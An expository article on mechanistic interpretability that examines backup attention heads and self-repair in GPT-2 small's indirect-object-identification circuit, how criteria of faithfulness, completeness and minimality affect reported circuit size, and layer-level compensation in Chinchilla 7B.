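# Backup heads, self-repair and the size of minimal faithful circuits in language models

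## Circuits, ablation and what "minimal" means

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out which computations inside a trained network produce its behaviour. Researchers in the field often present their findings as a circuit, a small subset of the model's parts that they claim carries out a particular task. A common way to find a circuit is to disable parts of the model and see how its behaviour changes. Self-repair interferes with this method, because later parts of a language model change in ways that make up for some of the damage. Disabling a part can therefore have little effect even if that part does most of the computation for the task in the intact model.

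The best-known example of backup heads comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022), which describes a circuit of 26 attention heads in OpenAI's GPT-2 small. Eight of the 26 are backup heads, which do little of the task until other heads fail. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) reports similar compensation between whole layers of a model with seven billion parameters. Backups make the size of a circuit hard to state, because including them adds parts that contribute almost nothing in normal operation. Whether to count them depends on what we require of a circuit.

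### The model as a running sum

Both models are transformers, as are most language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Each layer takes the current vectors as input and adds a new vector to each one. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself.

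Attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers both add to the residual stream. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head moves information between positions. It computes a set of weights over the tokens so far, takes a weighted mix of their residual streams, transforms it and adds the result at the current position. An MLP layer works on each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 heads in all, and the label 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

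After the last layer the model normalizes the total, which means roughly that it divides the vector by a measure $\sigma$ of its overall size. It then computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Write $x_0$ for the starting vector, $a_l$ and $m_l$ for what the attention and MLP parts of layer $l$ add, and $w_i$ for the fixed direction that stands for token $i$. Then

$$\text{logit}_i = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(x_0 + \sum_l a_l + \sum_l m_l\Big)\cdot w_i .$$

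A higher logit means a higher probability that token $i$ comes next. If $\sigma$ is fixed, the formula writes each logit as a sum of contributions, one from each component. But $\sigma$ depends on all the components together, so removing one component also rescales the contributions of the others.

### The task with Mary and John

Much of the evidence on backups comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI). One test sentence begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The model must complete it with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects.

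"Interpretability in the Wild" scored GPT-2 small by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, the model averaged 3.56 and ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A logit difference is the natural logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so 3.56 corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The measure ignores all other words, though they received about half the probability, and the right name received 49% on average.

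A circuit for this task is a part of the model's computational graph, whose nodes are components and whose edges carry one component's output to another's input. Since every component adds to the shared stream, nearly every later component has an edge from every earlier one, and the edges far outnumber the nodes. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph of GPT-2 small with roughly 32,500 edges. Circuit size therefore has no natural unit. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit are 18% of the model's heads, but Wang and colleagues put the circuit at 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position, because they count each head only at the positions where it does its job. The figure of 26 also leaves out the MLP layers, which they left intact in all their circuit tests. Those layers do affect the task, since the logit difference fell to −1.1 when the researchers disabled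 every MLP after the first layer.

### Switching parts off

Researchers ablate, or disable, a component by overwriting its output while the model runs. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over some set of texts, which removes whatever varies from text to text and keeps whatever is constant. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on a different text.

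Replacing activations with zeros is the simplest choice and the most arbitrary, since later components may depend on a constant signal that has nothing to do with the task. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example from a small model answering questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while giving the same neurons their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, averaging over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names in place of two, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Those sentences keep the grammar but have no right answer. An average over ordinary IOI sentences would have kept a clue, because one name occurs twice in all of them. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery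 for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) supports resampling instead, citing the objection that both zeros and means take the model too far from any state it could really be in. The choice of replacement values can change the reported size of a circuit.

Resampling can be done in two directions. In noising, the researcher runs the model on a normal sentence and puts in activations from a corrupted one to see what breaks the behaviour. In denoising, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted sentence and puts in activations from the normal one to see what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that noising tests whether a part is necessary, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, noising one does nothing because the other still works, but denoising one brings the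 answer back. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads this way, as inputs to an OR gate. The direction of the test also affects which redundant parts an automated search algorithm keeps.

McGrath and colleagues define the total effect of an ablation as the change in the output when later components can change in response. The direct effect is the change when every other component is held at its value from the intact run. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference, and a later head that normally adds nothing adds 1.5 once the first is ablated. The direct effect of ablating the first head is −2 and the total effect is −0.5, and the difference of 1.5 is self-repair. Without self-repair, one would expect the total effect to be at least as large in magnitude as the direct effect, because the ablation also harms later components that depend on the first head.

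Wang and colleagues measured direct effects with path patching, a method they developed, which holds all other attention heads fixed but recomputes the MLP layers. Their definition of "direct" is slightly looser than the one above because it includes effects that pass from a head through the MLPs to the logits.

### Three criteria for a circuit

We can use these tools to run a circuit on its own. Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ a circuit, and let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference over IOI sentences when everything outside $C$ is ablated. $F(M)$ is then the intact model's average logit difference, 3.56. Wang and colleagues defined three criteria in terms of $F$.

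Faithfulness asks that the circuit alone perform about as well as the model, so that

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. For their 26 heads the gap is 0.46, and the circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference. Other researchers prefer a ratio. In Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that find circuits, a score of 1 means that the circuit matches the model and a score of 0 that it does no better than a model with every component ablated.

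Completeness asks that circuit and model go on matching when both lose the same parts. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $C \setminus K$ means $C$ without the parts in $K$. If the model holds up after the removal and the circuit collapses, the model has some resource that the circuit lacks. This is a demanding test, and in practice nobody can finish it. Even counting heads alone, a circuit of 26 has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads with the same role, and subsets that a greedy search had picked to make the score as bad as possible. A test of this kind can show that a circuit is incomplete and can never quite show the opposite.

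Minimality asks that the circuit contain no passengers. For every part $v$ there should be some set $K$ of other parts in the circuit for which the score

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is high. In words: first remove $K$, then remove $v$ as well, and see whether the second step makes a difference. This is the formula in the caption to the paper's plot of the scores. The running text has a misprint that compares $F(C \setminus \{v\})$ with $F(C \setminus K)$. Taken literally, that version would let a useless head pass, since one could choose $K$ to be all the rest of the circuit and credit the head with the damage.

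Head 2.2 is one of two heads that carry information from each token to the next. With the other, 4.11, already removed, the circuit's logit difference is 1.75. Removing 2.2 as well lowers it to 1.31, so the minimality score of 2.2 is 0.44, about 12% of the model's logit difference of 3.56.

The freedom to choose $K$ makes this criterion lenient. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, applied a stricter one, testing whether any single head was necessary in the intact network when Qwen3-4B labelled sentences after a few examples. Among the heads that copy the label from the examples, ablating any one reduced the model's margin by at most 0.09, while ablating twenty together reduced it by 0.74. They note that a head could still count as necessary under the 2022 criterion once others are removed, and that they did not test this. The larger joint loss does not necessarily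 indicate backup, because twenty heads that each contribute a little under 0.04 would produce the same loss without any compensation.

### Two routes of three heads

A circuit can meet some of the criteria and fail others when a model has two ways of doing the same thing. Wang and colleagues introduce completeness with an example like the one below, which adds numbers. Suppose a model performs a task through two identical routes, A and B. Each route is a chain of three heads and fails if any of them is missing. The logit difference is 3 if at least one route works and 0 if neither does.

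Ablating any one of the six heads changes nothing, because the other route is still intact. A researcher who noised the heads one at a time would conclude that none of them matters, but ablating one head from each route reduces the logit difference to 0.

For a transformer to lose one of two routes with no change in its output, something later in the model has to respond to the loss. The residual stream adds the routes' contributions, so if each route always contributed 3, the total would be 6, and losing one would lower it by 3. One possibility is that route B contributes nothing while route A is running and takes over as a backup when A fails.

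Three candidate circuits show how the criteria judge the example. The score for incompleteness is the worst over all choices of $K$.

| Circuit | Heads | Logit difference alone | Worst incompleteness score | Heads that pass minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Route A and one head of B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 of 4 |
| Routes A and B | 6 | 3 | 0 | 6 of 6 |

Route A alone is perfectly faithful but incomplete. Let $K$ be any one of its heads. Without $K$, the circuit scores 0 while the model still scores 3 through route B, the largest possible difference. Adding one or two heads of route B does not help, because a route with a missing head does nothing, and the extra heads fail minimality for the same reason. Only the full set of six heads matches the model under every removal. It also passes minimality, although removing any single head from the full set does not change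 the score. For a head in route A, choose $K$ to be route B, and removing the head then lowers the score from 3 to 0. Of the 64 possible subsets of the six heads, 15 are faithful and exactly one is complete.

The circuit of three heads and the circuit of six both count as minimal by the 2022 criterion, but they would not both count under most other uses of the word. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026), whose experiments concern image models, distinguishes four grades of minimality, all relative to some test of faithfulness. A circuit that passes the test is quasi-minimal if it has at least one part whose removal makes it fail, and locally minimal if removing any single part makes it fail. It is subset-minimal if removing any set of parts makes it fail, and cardinally minimal if no passing circuit in the model has fewer parts. Route A satisfies all four definitions.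 The circuit of six heads does not satisfy even the weakest, because it still passes after losing any single head. If the test requires completeness as well as faithfulness, the circuit of six satisfies all four definitions and route A satisfies none, because it fails the test itself.

In this example, a search that removes parts for as long as the circuit stays faithful will end with three heads. It can remove the first head it tries without reducing faithfulness, and the other two heads on that route then contribute nothing. Which route survives depends on the order in which the search tries the heads. The MIB benchmark has a related bias. Mueller and colleagues score a method by the faithfulness of its circuits at a range of sizes, which favors methods that reach high faithfulness with few edges. In the example, a method gets full credit once its circuit includes one complete route, and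 adding the other route doesn't raise its score.

Chains A and B are idealized, but pretrained models do contain roughly similar alternatives. For the same task in GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that shared only 96 edges and each ranked the right name first in every test sentence. This is good evidence that a faithful circuit need not be unique, at least when the test is accuracy and not the exact logit difference. It is weaker evidence for two independent routes. When the researchers removed the first circuit and kept everything else, including over 90% of the second, accuracy fell to 46%, which is about chance. (They call this test "completeness", but it differs from the criterion above.) They distinguish their finding from backup behaviour because both circuits are available without any ablation. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of a group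 of 12 neurons on two-step riddles. In 17 of the 28 cases where overwriting the whole group changed the model's preferred answer, overwriting either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to change it.

Researchers test whether a circuit is faithful by ablating everything outside it. With self-repair, unlike plain redundancy, that ablation can itself activate a backup. If route B is idle in the intact model and takes over only when route A is disabled, B alone will get a perfect score, because the test disables A. A faithful circuit could therefore, in principle, consist entirely of parts that do nothing in normal use. The more common worry is the opposite mistake. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a circuit can explain the intact model well but become incomplete under the intervention used to test it.

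In the example, the smallest faithful circuit therefore has three heads, while the smallest circuit that is both faithful and complete has six. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that researchers typically check that a set of parts is sufficient and do not claim that it is the smallest. When someone does report a minimal circuit, its size should include the backups only if they mean the smallest circuit that is complete as well as faithful.

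## GPT-2 small: eight backup heads in a circuit of 26

Wang and colleagues included backup heads in their IOI circuit because they wanted it to be complete as well as faithful. They came across these heads late in the search, when they ablated the three heads that did most to produce the answer and found, to their surprise, that the model's output still favored the correct name almost as strongly as before.

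### How the model picks the right name

The circuit finds the names so far (Mary, John, John), drops the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. Wang and colleagues identified the heads that do this with path patching. They worked backwards from the logits, replacing a head's output along one route at a time and recording how far the logit difference fell.

They first measured each head's direct effect on the logits at the last token. Only a few heads in the final layers had much effect. Three of them, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, raise the logit difference. These are the name movers, the primary heads for the last step of the algorithm. They put an average attention weight of 0.59 on "Mary" and copy what they attend to. To check that the copying was not specific to these sentences, the researchers computed what each name mover would write if it attended fully to a given name. That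 name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 instead lower the score of the name they attend to.

Four earlier heads make the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". The researchers found them by patching the routes into the name movers' queries, the vectors that heads use to determine where they attend. These four are called S-inhibition heads because they turn attention away from the subject (S), "John". Their signal consists mostly of the position of the first "John" and partly of the name itself. Reversing only the position signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing only the name signal lowered it to 1.77. The S-inhibition heads in turn depend on heads that detect the repeated name, either by attending from the second "John" to the first or by way of the token after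 the first "John".

| Class | Job in the example | Heads | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Pass information about the first "John" to the next token | 2.2, 4.11 | 2 |
| Duplicate-token | Attend from the second "John" to the first | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 3 |
| Induction | Detect the repetition through the token after the first "John" | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 4 |
| S-inhibition | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 4 |
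| Name mover | Copy "Mary" to the output | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 3 |
| Negative name mover | Lower the score of the name they attend to | 10.7, 11.10 | 2 |
| Backup name mover | Copy "Mary" when the name movers fail | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | 8 |

### Knocking out all three name movers

Every class the researchers had found contained more than one head, so they suspected they had missed some copies. They mean-ablated heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 together. The logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4, even though these heads had the largest positive direct effects of any in the model.

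Wang and colleagues then repeated the first round of path patching with the three name movers still ablated. Some heads that had helped only slightly in the intact model were now the main contributors. For example, Gong and colleagues later measured head 10.6's direct contribution to the logit difference at 0.07 in the intact model and 0.21 with the name movers removed.

The negative name movers changed too. Both suppressed the right answer less, and 10.7 even began to promote it. Part of the repair therefore came from weaker suppression, which the label "backup" does not cover. The negative heads were already in the circuit, so if they had supplied all of the repair, the circuit would have needed no extra heads to account for it.

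Wang and colleagues did not know what caused the compensation but suspected dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

### Why eight

The number eight comes from a cut-off. Wang and colleagues included every head that was not already in another class and whose direct effect on the logit difference exceeded 2% after the knockout, a choice they call arbitrary. Some S-inhibition heads also had a direct effect on the logits after the knockout, but they were already in the circuit. The circuit's total size also changed during the project, from 28 heads in seven classes in an earlier workshop abstract to 26. They report that the exact choice of backups makes little difference to how the circuit behaves, which supports their account of the circuit more than the exact number of heads.

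The eight backup heads behave differently from one another in the intact model. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 resemble name movers in where they attend and what they write. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, which does little to separate "Mary" from "John". Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and mostly promotes "John", the wrong answer. Head 9.7 attends to the second "John". Wang and colleagues describe head 9.7 as copying that name in their main text, but as writing negatively in an appendix. They say they did not thoroughly investigate the differences among the eight heads.

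The cut-off is also weak because it depends on how much a head influences the logits after the knockout, not on how much that influence has grown. Heads 9.0 and 9.7, for example, take over no work from the ablated heads, since they must write exactly the same vectors after the knockout as before. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so ablating 9.6 and 9.9 cannot change their inputs, and neither can ablating 10.0, which is a layer later. The measured effects of 9.0 and 9.7 can still shift, because path patching recomputes the later MLP layers and the final normalization.

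So at most six of the eight can be backups in the strict sense of heads that change what they do. The four in layer 10 can respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9 but not of 10.0, which is in their own layer. Only 11.2 and 11.9 come after all three name movers. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 may still belong in the circuit, because a small, steady contribution matters more once the large ones are gone, but they aren't examples of self-repair.

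### Thirteen heads or 26

As a baseline, Wang and colleagues also tested what they call a naive circuit, which has 13 heads: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, two induction heads, two duplicate-token heads and the two previous-token heads. It is half the size of the full circuit because it leaves out all eight backups, both negative name movers, two induction heads and one duplicate-token head.

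The naive circuit is also at least as faithful as the full circuit. Its average logit difference is within 0.1 (about 3%) of the model's 3.56, while the full circuit's is off by 0.46 (13%). Wang and colleagues call the two scores comparable, but the smaller circuit is closer to the model on this measure.

That a circuit can get closer to the model by losing half its heads sounds odd, and the negative name movers are probably much of the reason. In one of the minimality tests, removing both of them raised the full circuit's logit difference from 2.62 to 4.07. The naive circuit omits these two heads, which pull the score down, together with others that push it up, and the omissions may roughly cancel. Faithfulness as defined here compares two averages, so a circuit can score well because its errors happen to balance. (The figure of 2.62 for the whole circuit does not fit the headline result,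 since a gap of 0.46 implies 3.10. The minimality figures may come from a different run and are best compared only with one another.)

If faithfulness were the only criterion, there would be no reason to report 26 heads. The 13 in the naive circuit would be enough, and none of them is a backup. The other heads are included for completeness. As in the example of the two routes, the naive circuit and the full model respond differently to the same removal. Without the three name movers, the naive circuit has no head that copies names to the output, while the full model loses only 5% of its logit difference, as the knockout showed.

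Wang and colleagues tested both circuits by removing ten random sets of heads and by removing each class of heads in turn. The full circuit stayed close to the model in all of these tests, while the naive circuit often fell far below it. With its 13 additional heads, the full circuit thus behaved more like the model when heads were removed, but matched the intact model somewhat less closely. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the backup heads, because the two circuits also differ in five other heads.

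### How a backup passes the minimality test

The backups pass the minimality test because researchers can remove other heads first. For six of the eight backups, Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers, then removed the backups one after another and credited each with the change its removal caused.

| Backup removed | Removed beforehand | Logit difference before | Logit difference after | Minimality score |
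|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | The three name movers | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.23 |
| 10.6 | The same and 10.10 | 1.88 | 1.65 | 0.23 |
| 10.2 | The same and 10.6 | 1.65 | 1.49 | 0.16 |
| 10.1 | The same and 10.2 | 1.49 | 1.37 | 0.12 |
| 11.2 | The same and 10.1 | 1.37 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| 9.7 | The same and 11.2 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| 9.0 | All other name movers and backups, and both negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
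| 11.9 | All other name movers and backups, and both negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 |

The first six together account for a fall from 2.11 to 0.81, so as a group they contribute most of what remains once the name movers are gone. The last two are marginal. A score of 0.04 is 1.1% of the model's logit difference, and even that was reached only after removing every other name mover and backup, plus both negative heads. The minimality criterion requires a high score but sets no threshold. Wang and colleagues were satisfied that every head in the circuit reached at least 1%. With a threshold of 2%, the figure they had used to select the backups, heads 9.0 and 11.9 would have failed and the circuit would have had 24 heads.

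The individual scores are hard to compare because each depends on which heads had already been removed. Head 11.2 has the highest score, although in the intact model it mostly promotes the wrong name. It was tested after four other backups had been removed, and it may have been compensating for them as well as for the name movers. Head 9.0, which resembles a name mover, has one of the two lowest scores. A head's behavior in the intact model was evidently a poor guide to its importance once other heads were removed.

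Self-repair also affected the name movers' scores. Removing head 9.9 from the circuit lowered the logit difference from 2.62 to 2.26, and removing 10.0 as well lowered it to 1.91. Removing 9.6 after that raised it to 2.11. The minimality score is an absolute value, so 9.6 passes with 0.20 even though the circuit did better without it. The most likely explanation is that losing 9.6, the last name mover, changed the later heads' contribution by more than 9.6 itself had been contributing. If the score had counted only falls in performance, with the same order of removal, 9.6 would have looked superfluous despite being one of the three most important heads in the circuit.

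These figures also suggest that the eight backup heads do not reproduce all of the model's compensation. Removing the three name movers lowered the circuit's logit difference by 19%, from 2.62 to 2.11, compared with 5% in the full model. This comparison is rough because the starting value is in doubt.

### A search for the worst case

Wang and colleagues designed their greedy search to be a harsher test than removing heads at random or by class. Starting with nothing removed, the search drew ten random heads at each step from what was left of the full circuit (five for the naive circuit, to keep the randomness similar) and removed the one that gave the worst score. They ran the search ten times.

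The search found sets with incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's logit difference, so the 26-head circuit falls far short of the definition of completeness. The naive circuit reached similarly high scores. Doubling the number of heads helped with typical knockouts but made no clear difference in the worst case.

Wang and colleagues list four of the sets and say that they are hard to interpret because each mixes heads from several classes. But all four contain at least one induction head and at least one previous-token head, and only one contains a backup. One set consists of 10.7, 5.5, 2.2 and 4.11, so it leaves all three name movers and all eight backups in place. In that case the circuit is probably missing other heads that help the model detect that "John" occurs twice, rather than a ninth backup name mover. The researchers had found the backups by knocking out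 the name movers as a group and patching again. If they had done the same for the earlier classes, they might have found a circuit of more than 26 heads.

### Are backups a separate kind of head?

Wang and colleagues found some evidence that backup name movers do more than stand in for other heads, despite their name. When they ran GPT-2 small on sequences of random tokens repeated twice, most of the name movers and backups promoted the correct next token with nothing ablated. They also remark that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, and that parts are more likely to look redundant when one studies only a narrow range of a model's behavior. Two heads that do the same thing on IOI sentences may differ on other text.

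In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) observed backups moving names on more general text while the name movers were intact. They also fed the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began to move names. They interpret this as both groups responding to the same signal that a name is needed. The name movers come first and remove the signal, and if they are missing it reaches the backups. The second experiment is crude because, as they point out, it is equivalent to zeroing every head and MLP layer in between. The explanation also doesn't fit all eight heads, since 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as two of the name movers and cannot be affected by whether those two remove the signal. It is plausible for the other six, and it requires no dedicated repair mechanism.

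Many heads in GPT-2 small can copy names. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) introduced MAPS, a method for inferring a head's function from its weights without running the model. They multiply the weights that determine a head's output by the vectors for the tokens in the vocabulary. This gives every pair of tokens a score for how strongly the head would promote the second if it attended to the first. A head counts as a name copier if, for at least 15% of the names in a list, the name itself gets the top score.

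By this test, 24 of the model's 144 heads can copy names, including all three name movers. Of the other 21, six are among the eight backups, and 15 are heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed as backups. MAPS missed the remaining two backups, one of which Elhelo and Geva describe as a negative backup, presumably 9.7.

These 15 heads are not necessarily backups missing from the circuit, because MAPS measures what a head writes when it attends to a name, not whether it ever attends to one. For example, head 8.11 has a name-copying score of 0.88 based on its weights, but when Elhelo and Geva ran the model on "This is a document about" followed by a name, the head copied the name only 23% of the time. The figure rose to 92% after a prompt that listed names paired with themselves. They did not ablate the name movers on IOI sentences to see whether any of the 15 would then start copying names.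 Their results suggest that the backups are less special than they seemed, since many heads can copy names and the context determines which of them do.

A more recent study questions whether the backups are ever really idle. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, weakened the name movers by degrees instead of removing them. They took pairs of IOI sentences with the two names exchanged and set the outputs of 9.6 and 9.9 to points on the line between their values for the two sentences. Write $\lambda$ for the position on that line, with 1 for the intact model, 0 for the midpoint, where the two heads favour neither name, and −1 for a complete exchange. At each setting they measured how much a later head $r$ contributed to the right answer, and fitted

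$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the head helps more as the name movers' signal weakens. If a head switched on only when the name movers failed, its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads in layers 10 and 11. Seven followed a straight line reasonably well, all with negative slopes. They conclude that the supposed backup is a coupling already active in the intact model, and that ablation merely releases it.

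The test covers ten heads on one task. Ahmad and colleagues checked their fitted lines at extra settings, all of which lie between the settings used for fitting. They acknowledge that this check shows a smooth response but doesn't rule out other smooth curves. A smooth response is still hard to reconcile with the idea that backup heads stay inactive until another part of the circuit breaks.

Their slopes also differ among the eight backup heads. Four of them, 11.2, 10.2, 11.9 and 10.10, have clearly negative slopes. The slopes of 10.1 and 10.6 are too close to zero to distinguish from no response, although all ten heads passed under a second convention for the replacement values. The near-zero slope of 10.6 is hard to reconcile with its contribution tripling when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers outright. The two interventions differ, however, and 10.6 may respond to outright removal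 but barely to the other intervention.

The negative head 10.7 has the steepest slope, at −0.89. The slopes of the six backups that the intervention could reach add up to −0.26. This sum is rough because the effects of single heads overlap, but it suggests that losing 9.6 and 9.9 affects 10.7 more than those six backups combined. Head 10.0, which Wang and colleagues count as a primary name mover, has a slope of −0.055, steeper than those of four of the six backups. Ahmad and colleagues also label 11.6 a backup, with a slope of −0.058, though it is not one of the 26 heads. A list of backups based on their response to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9 would exclude 9.0 and 9.7 and include 11.6. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 would be doubtful, and 10.0 would be both a name mover and a backup.

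## Chinchilla 7B: compensation between whole layers

The backup heads in GPT-2 small were found on one narrow task in a small model trained with dropout. McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found compensation in Chinchilla 7B, which is more than fifty times as large and was trained without dropout. They set out to automate ablation studies and turned to compensation when they looked at how repeated ablations changed the network's computations. They named it the Hydra effect, after the monster of Greek myth that grows new heads to replace any it loses, but they concede that the name is loose because the model does not fully recover.

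### One layer at a time

The model belongs to DeepMind's Chinchilla family and has seven billion parameters and 32 layers. McGrath and colleagues gave it 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which it should complete with "baseball". They tracked the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. Subtracting the average removes any change that affects all logits equally, since such a change doesn't alter the probabilities.

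They took the statements from a dataset called Counterfact and credited it to the 2022 paper on the IOI circuit, but it comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They probably used a smaller file of known facts from the same project, since its 1,209 records match their number of prompts. Ahmad and colleagues also used this file. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) examined 1,209 known Counterfact samples and judged them a poor basis for precise interpretation. About 365 concern facts obscure enough that a model may not have memorized them. This problem matters more for claims about how models store facts than for claims about compensation.

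For every prompt, McGrath and colleagues used resample ablation on each attention layer and each MLP layer in turn, at the last token only. A single replacement gave noisy results, so they ablated each layer with outputs from 15 other prompts, one at a time, and averaged the effects. Mean ablation would instead average the activations first and ablate once.

### Direct effects larger than total effects

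McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's direct contribution to the top token's logit, holding $\sigma$ fixed, and compared it with the total effect of ablating the layer. Without self-repair, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct contribution. For most prompts and layers it was smaller, and the two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers. The early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effects, as expected for layers whose output needs further processing.

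To find what had reduced the damage from an ablation, the researchers compared every layer's direct contribution before and after it. In the examples they show, which include an ablation of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the top token after the ablation, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many late MLP layers lower the top token's logit in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

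### Repair and erasure in a toy model

McGrath and colleagues use a very small model to show that two different mechanisms can hide an ablation. A first component copies the input, so $x = u$. A later component adds some function $f$ of what it receives, and the output is

$$y = x + f(x, u).$$

Now ablate the first component by setting $x = 0$. The output stays the same for either of these functions:

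$$f = -x \quad \text{(erasure)}$$

$$f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \quad \text{(self-repair)}$$

With an input of $u = 2$, the values are as follows.

| | $f$ in the intact model | Output $y$ | $f$ after setting $x = 0$ | Output $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In both rows $f$ rises by 2, which exactly offsets the loss of $x$. Both rows therefore count as self-repair in the broad sense, although McGrath and colleagues use the term here only for the second row.

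This difference matters for circuits because the repairing component is a backup, while the erasing component is active in the intact model, like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. A researcher can therefore find the erasing component without ablating anything. A total effect of zero is a fair summary under erasure, because $x$ and its eraser cancel and the output is 0 with or without them. It is misleading under self-repair, because $x$ supplies the intact model's entire output.

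Erasure can also be partial. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, one component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one responds by adding $-0.7x$, for a net contribution of $0.3x$. Ablating the first component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. By the usual measure, 70% of the loss has been repaired, yet no component has taken over the first one's function. This happens only if the later component responds to the earlier one. If a third component drives both, the negative contribution remains after the ablation and the logit falls by the full $x$.

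### How much of the loss comes back

To measure compensation over all the prompts, McGrath and colleagues add up the changes in direct effect downstream of the ablation. Write $\Delta\text{DE}$ for a layer's direct effect in the ablated run minus its direct effect in the intact run. When attention layer $k$ of $L$ is ablated, the compensatory effect is

$$\text{CE}_k = \sum_{l=k+1}^{L} \Delta\text{DE}(a_l) + \sum_{l=k}^{L} \Delta\text{DE}(m_l).$$

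The first sum covers the later attention layers. The second covers the MLP layers and starts at layer $k$, because each layer's MLP runs after its attention. If layer $k$ contributed $D$ to the logit and the ablation brings that contribution to about zero, the logit changes by roughly $-D + \text{CE}_k$, ignoring any change in the final normalization.

For each attention layer, the researchers then fitted a straight line across prompts, relating the compensatory effect to the direct effect. The fit was good in the middle of the network and poor at both ends. It was best at layer 23, where the line explained 92% of the variance. The size of layer 23's direct effect on a prompt therefore predicts the size of the later layers' response very well, but the 92% is not the share of the damage that those layers undo.

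The share of the loss that later layers restore depends on the slope of the line, which was below one at every layer past layer 13, so ablation still lowered the logit. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the loss. Ablating a middle layer that contributed 1 to the logit would therefore lower the logit by only about 0.3.

The source of the compensation changed with depth. After early ablations, changes in the attention layers contributed more. By layer 22 the MLP response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLPs erasing less. The study's best-known number is therefore good evidence of compensation but poor evidence of backup heads, because it describes a layer where the Hydra effect in the strict sense, a later attention layer doing more, had almost disappeared.

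### Erasure in models nobody has ablated

If late MLPs erase what earlier layers write, the effect should also appear in ordinary runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In five of the families, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, so each layer, mainly through its MLP, partly undid what the previous layer had written.

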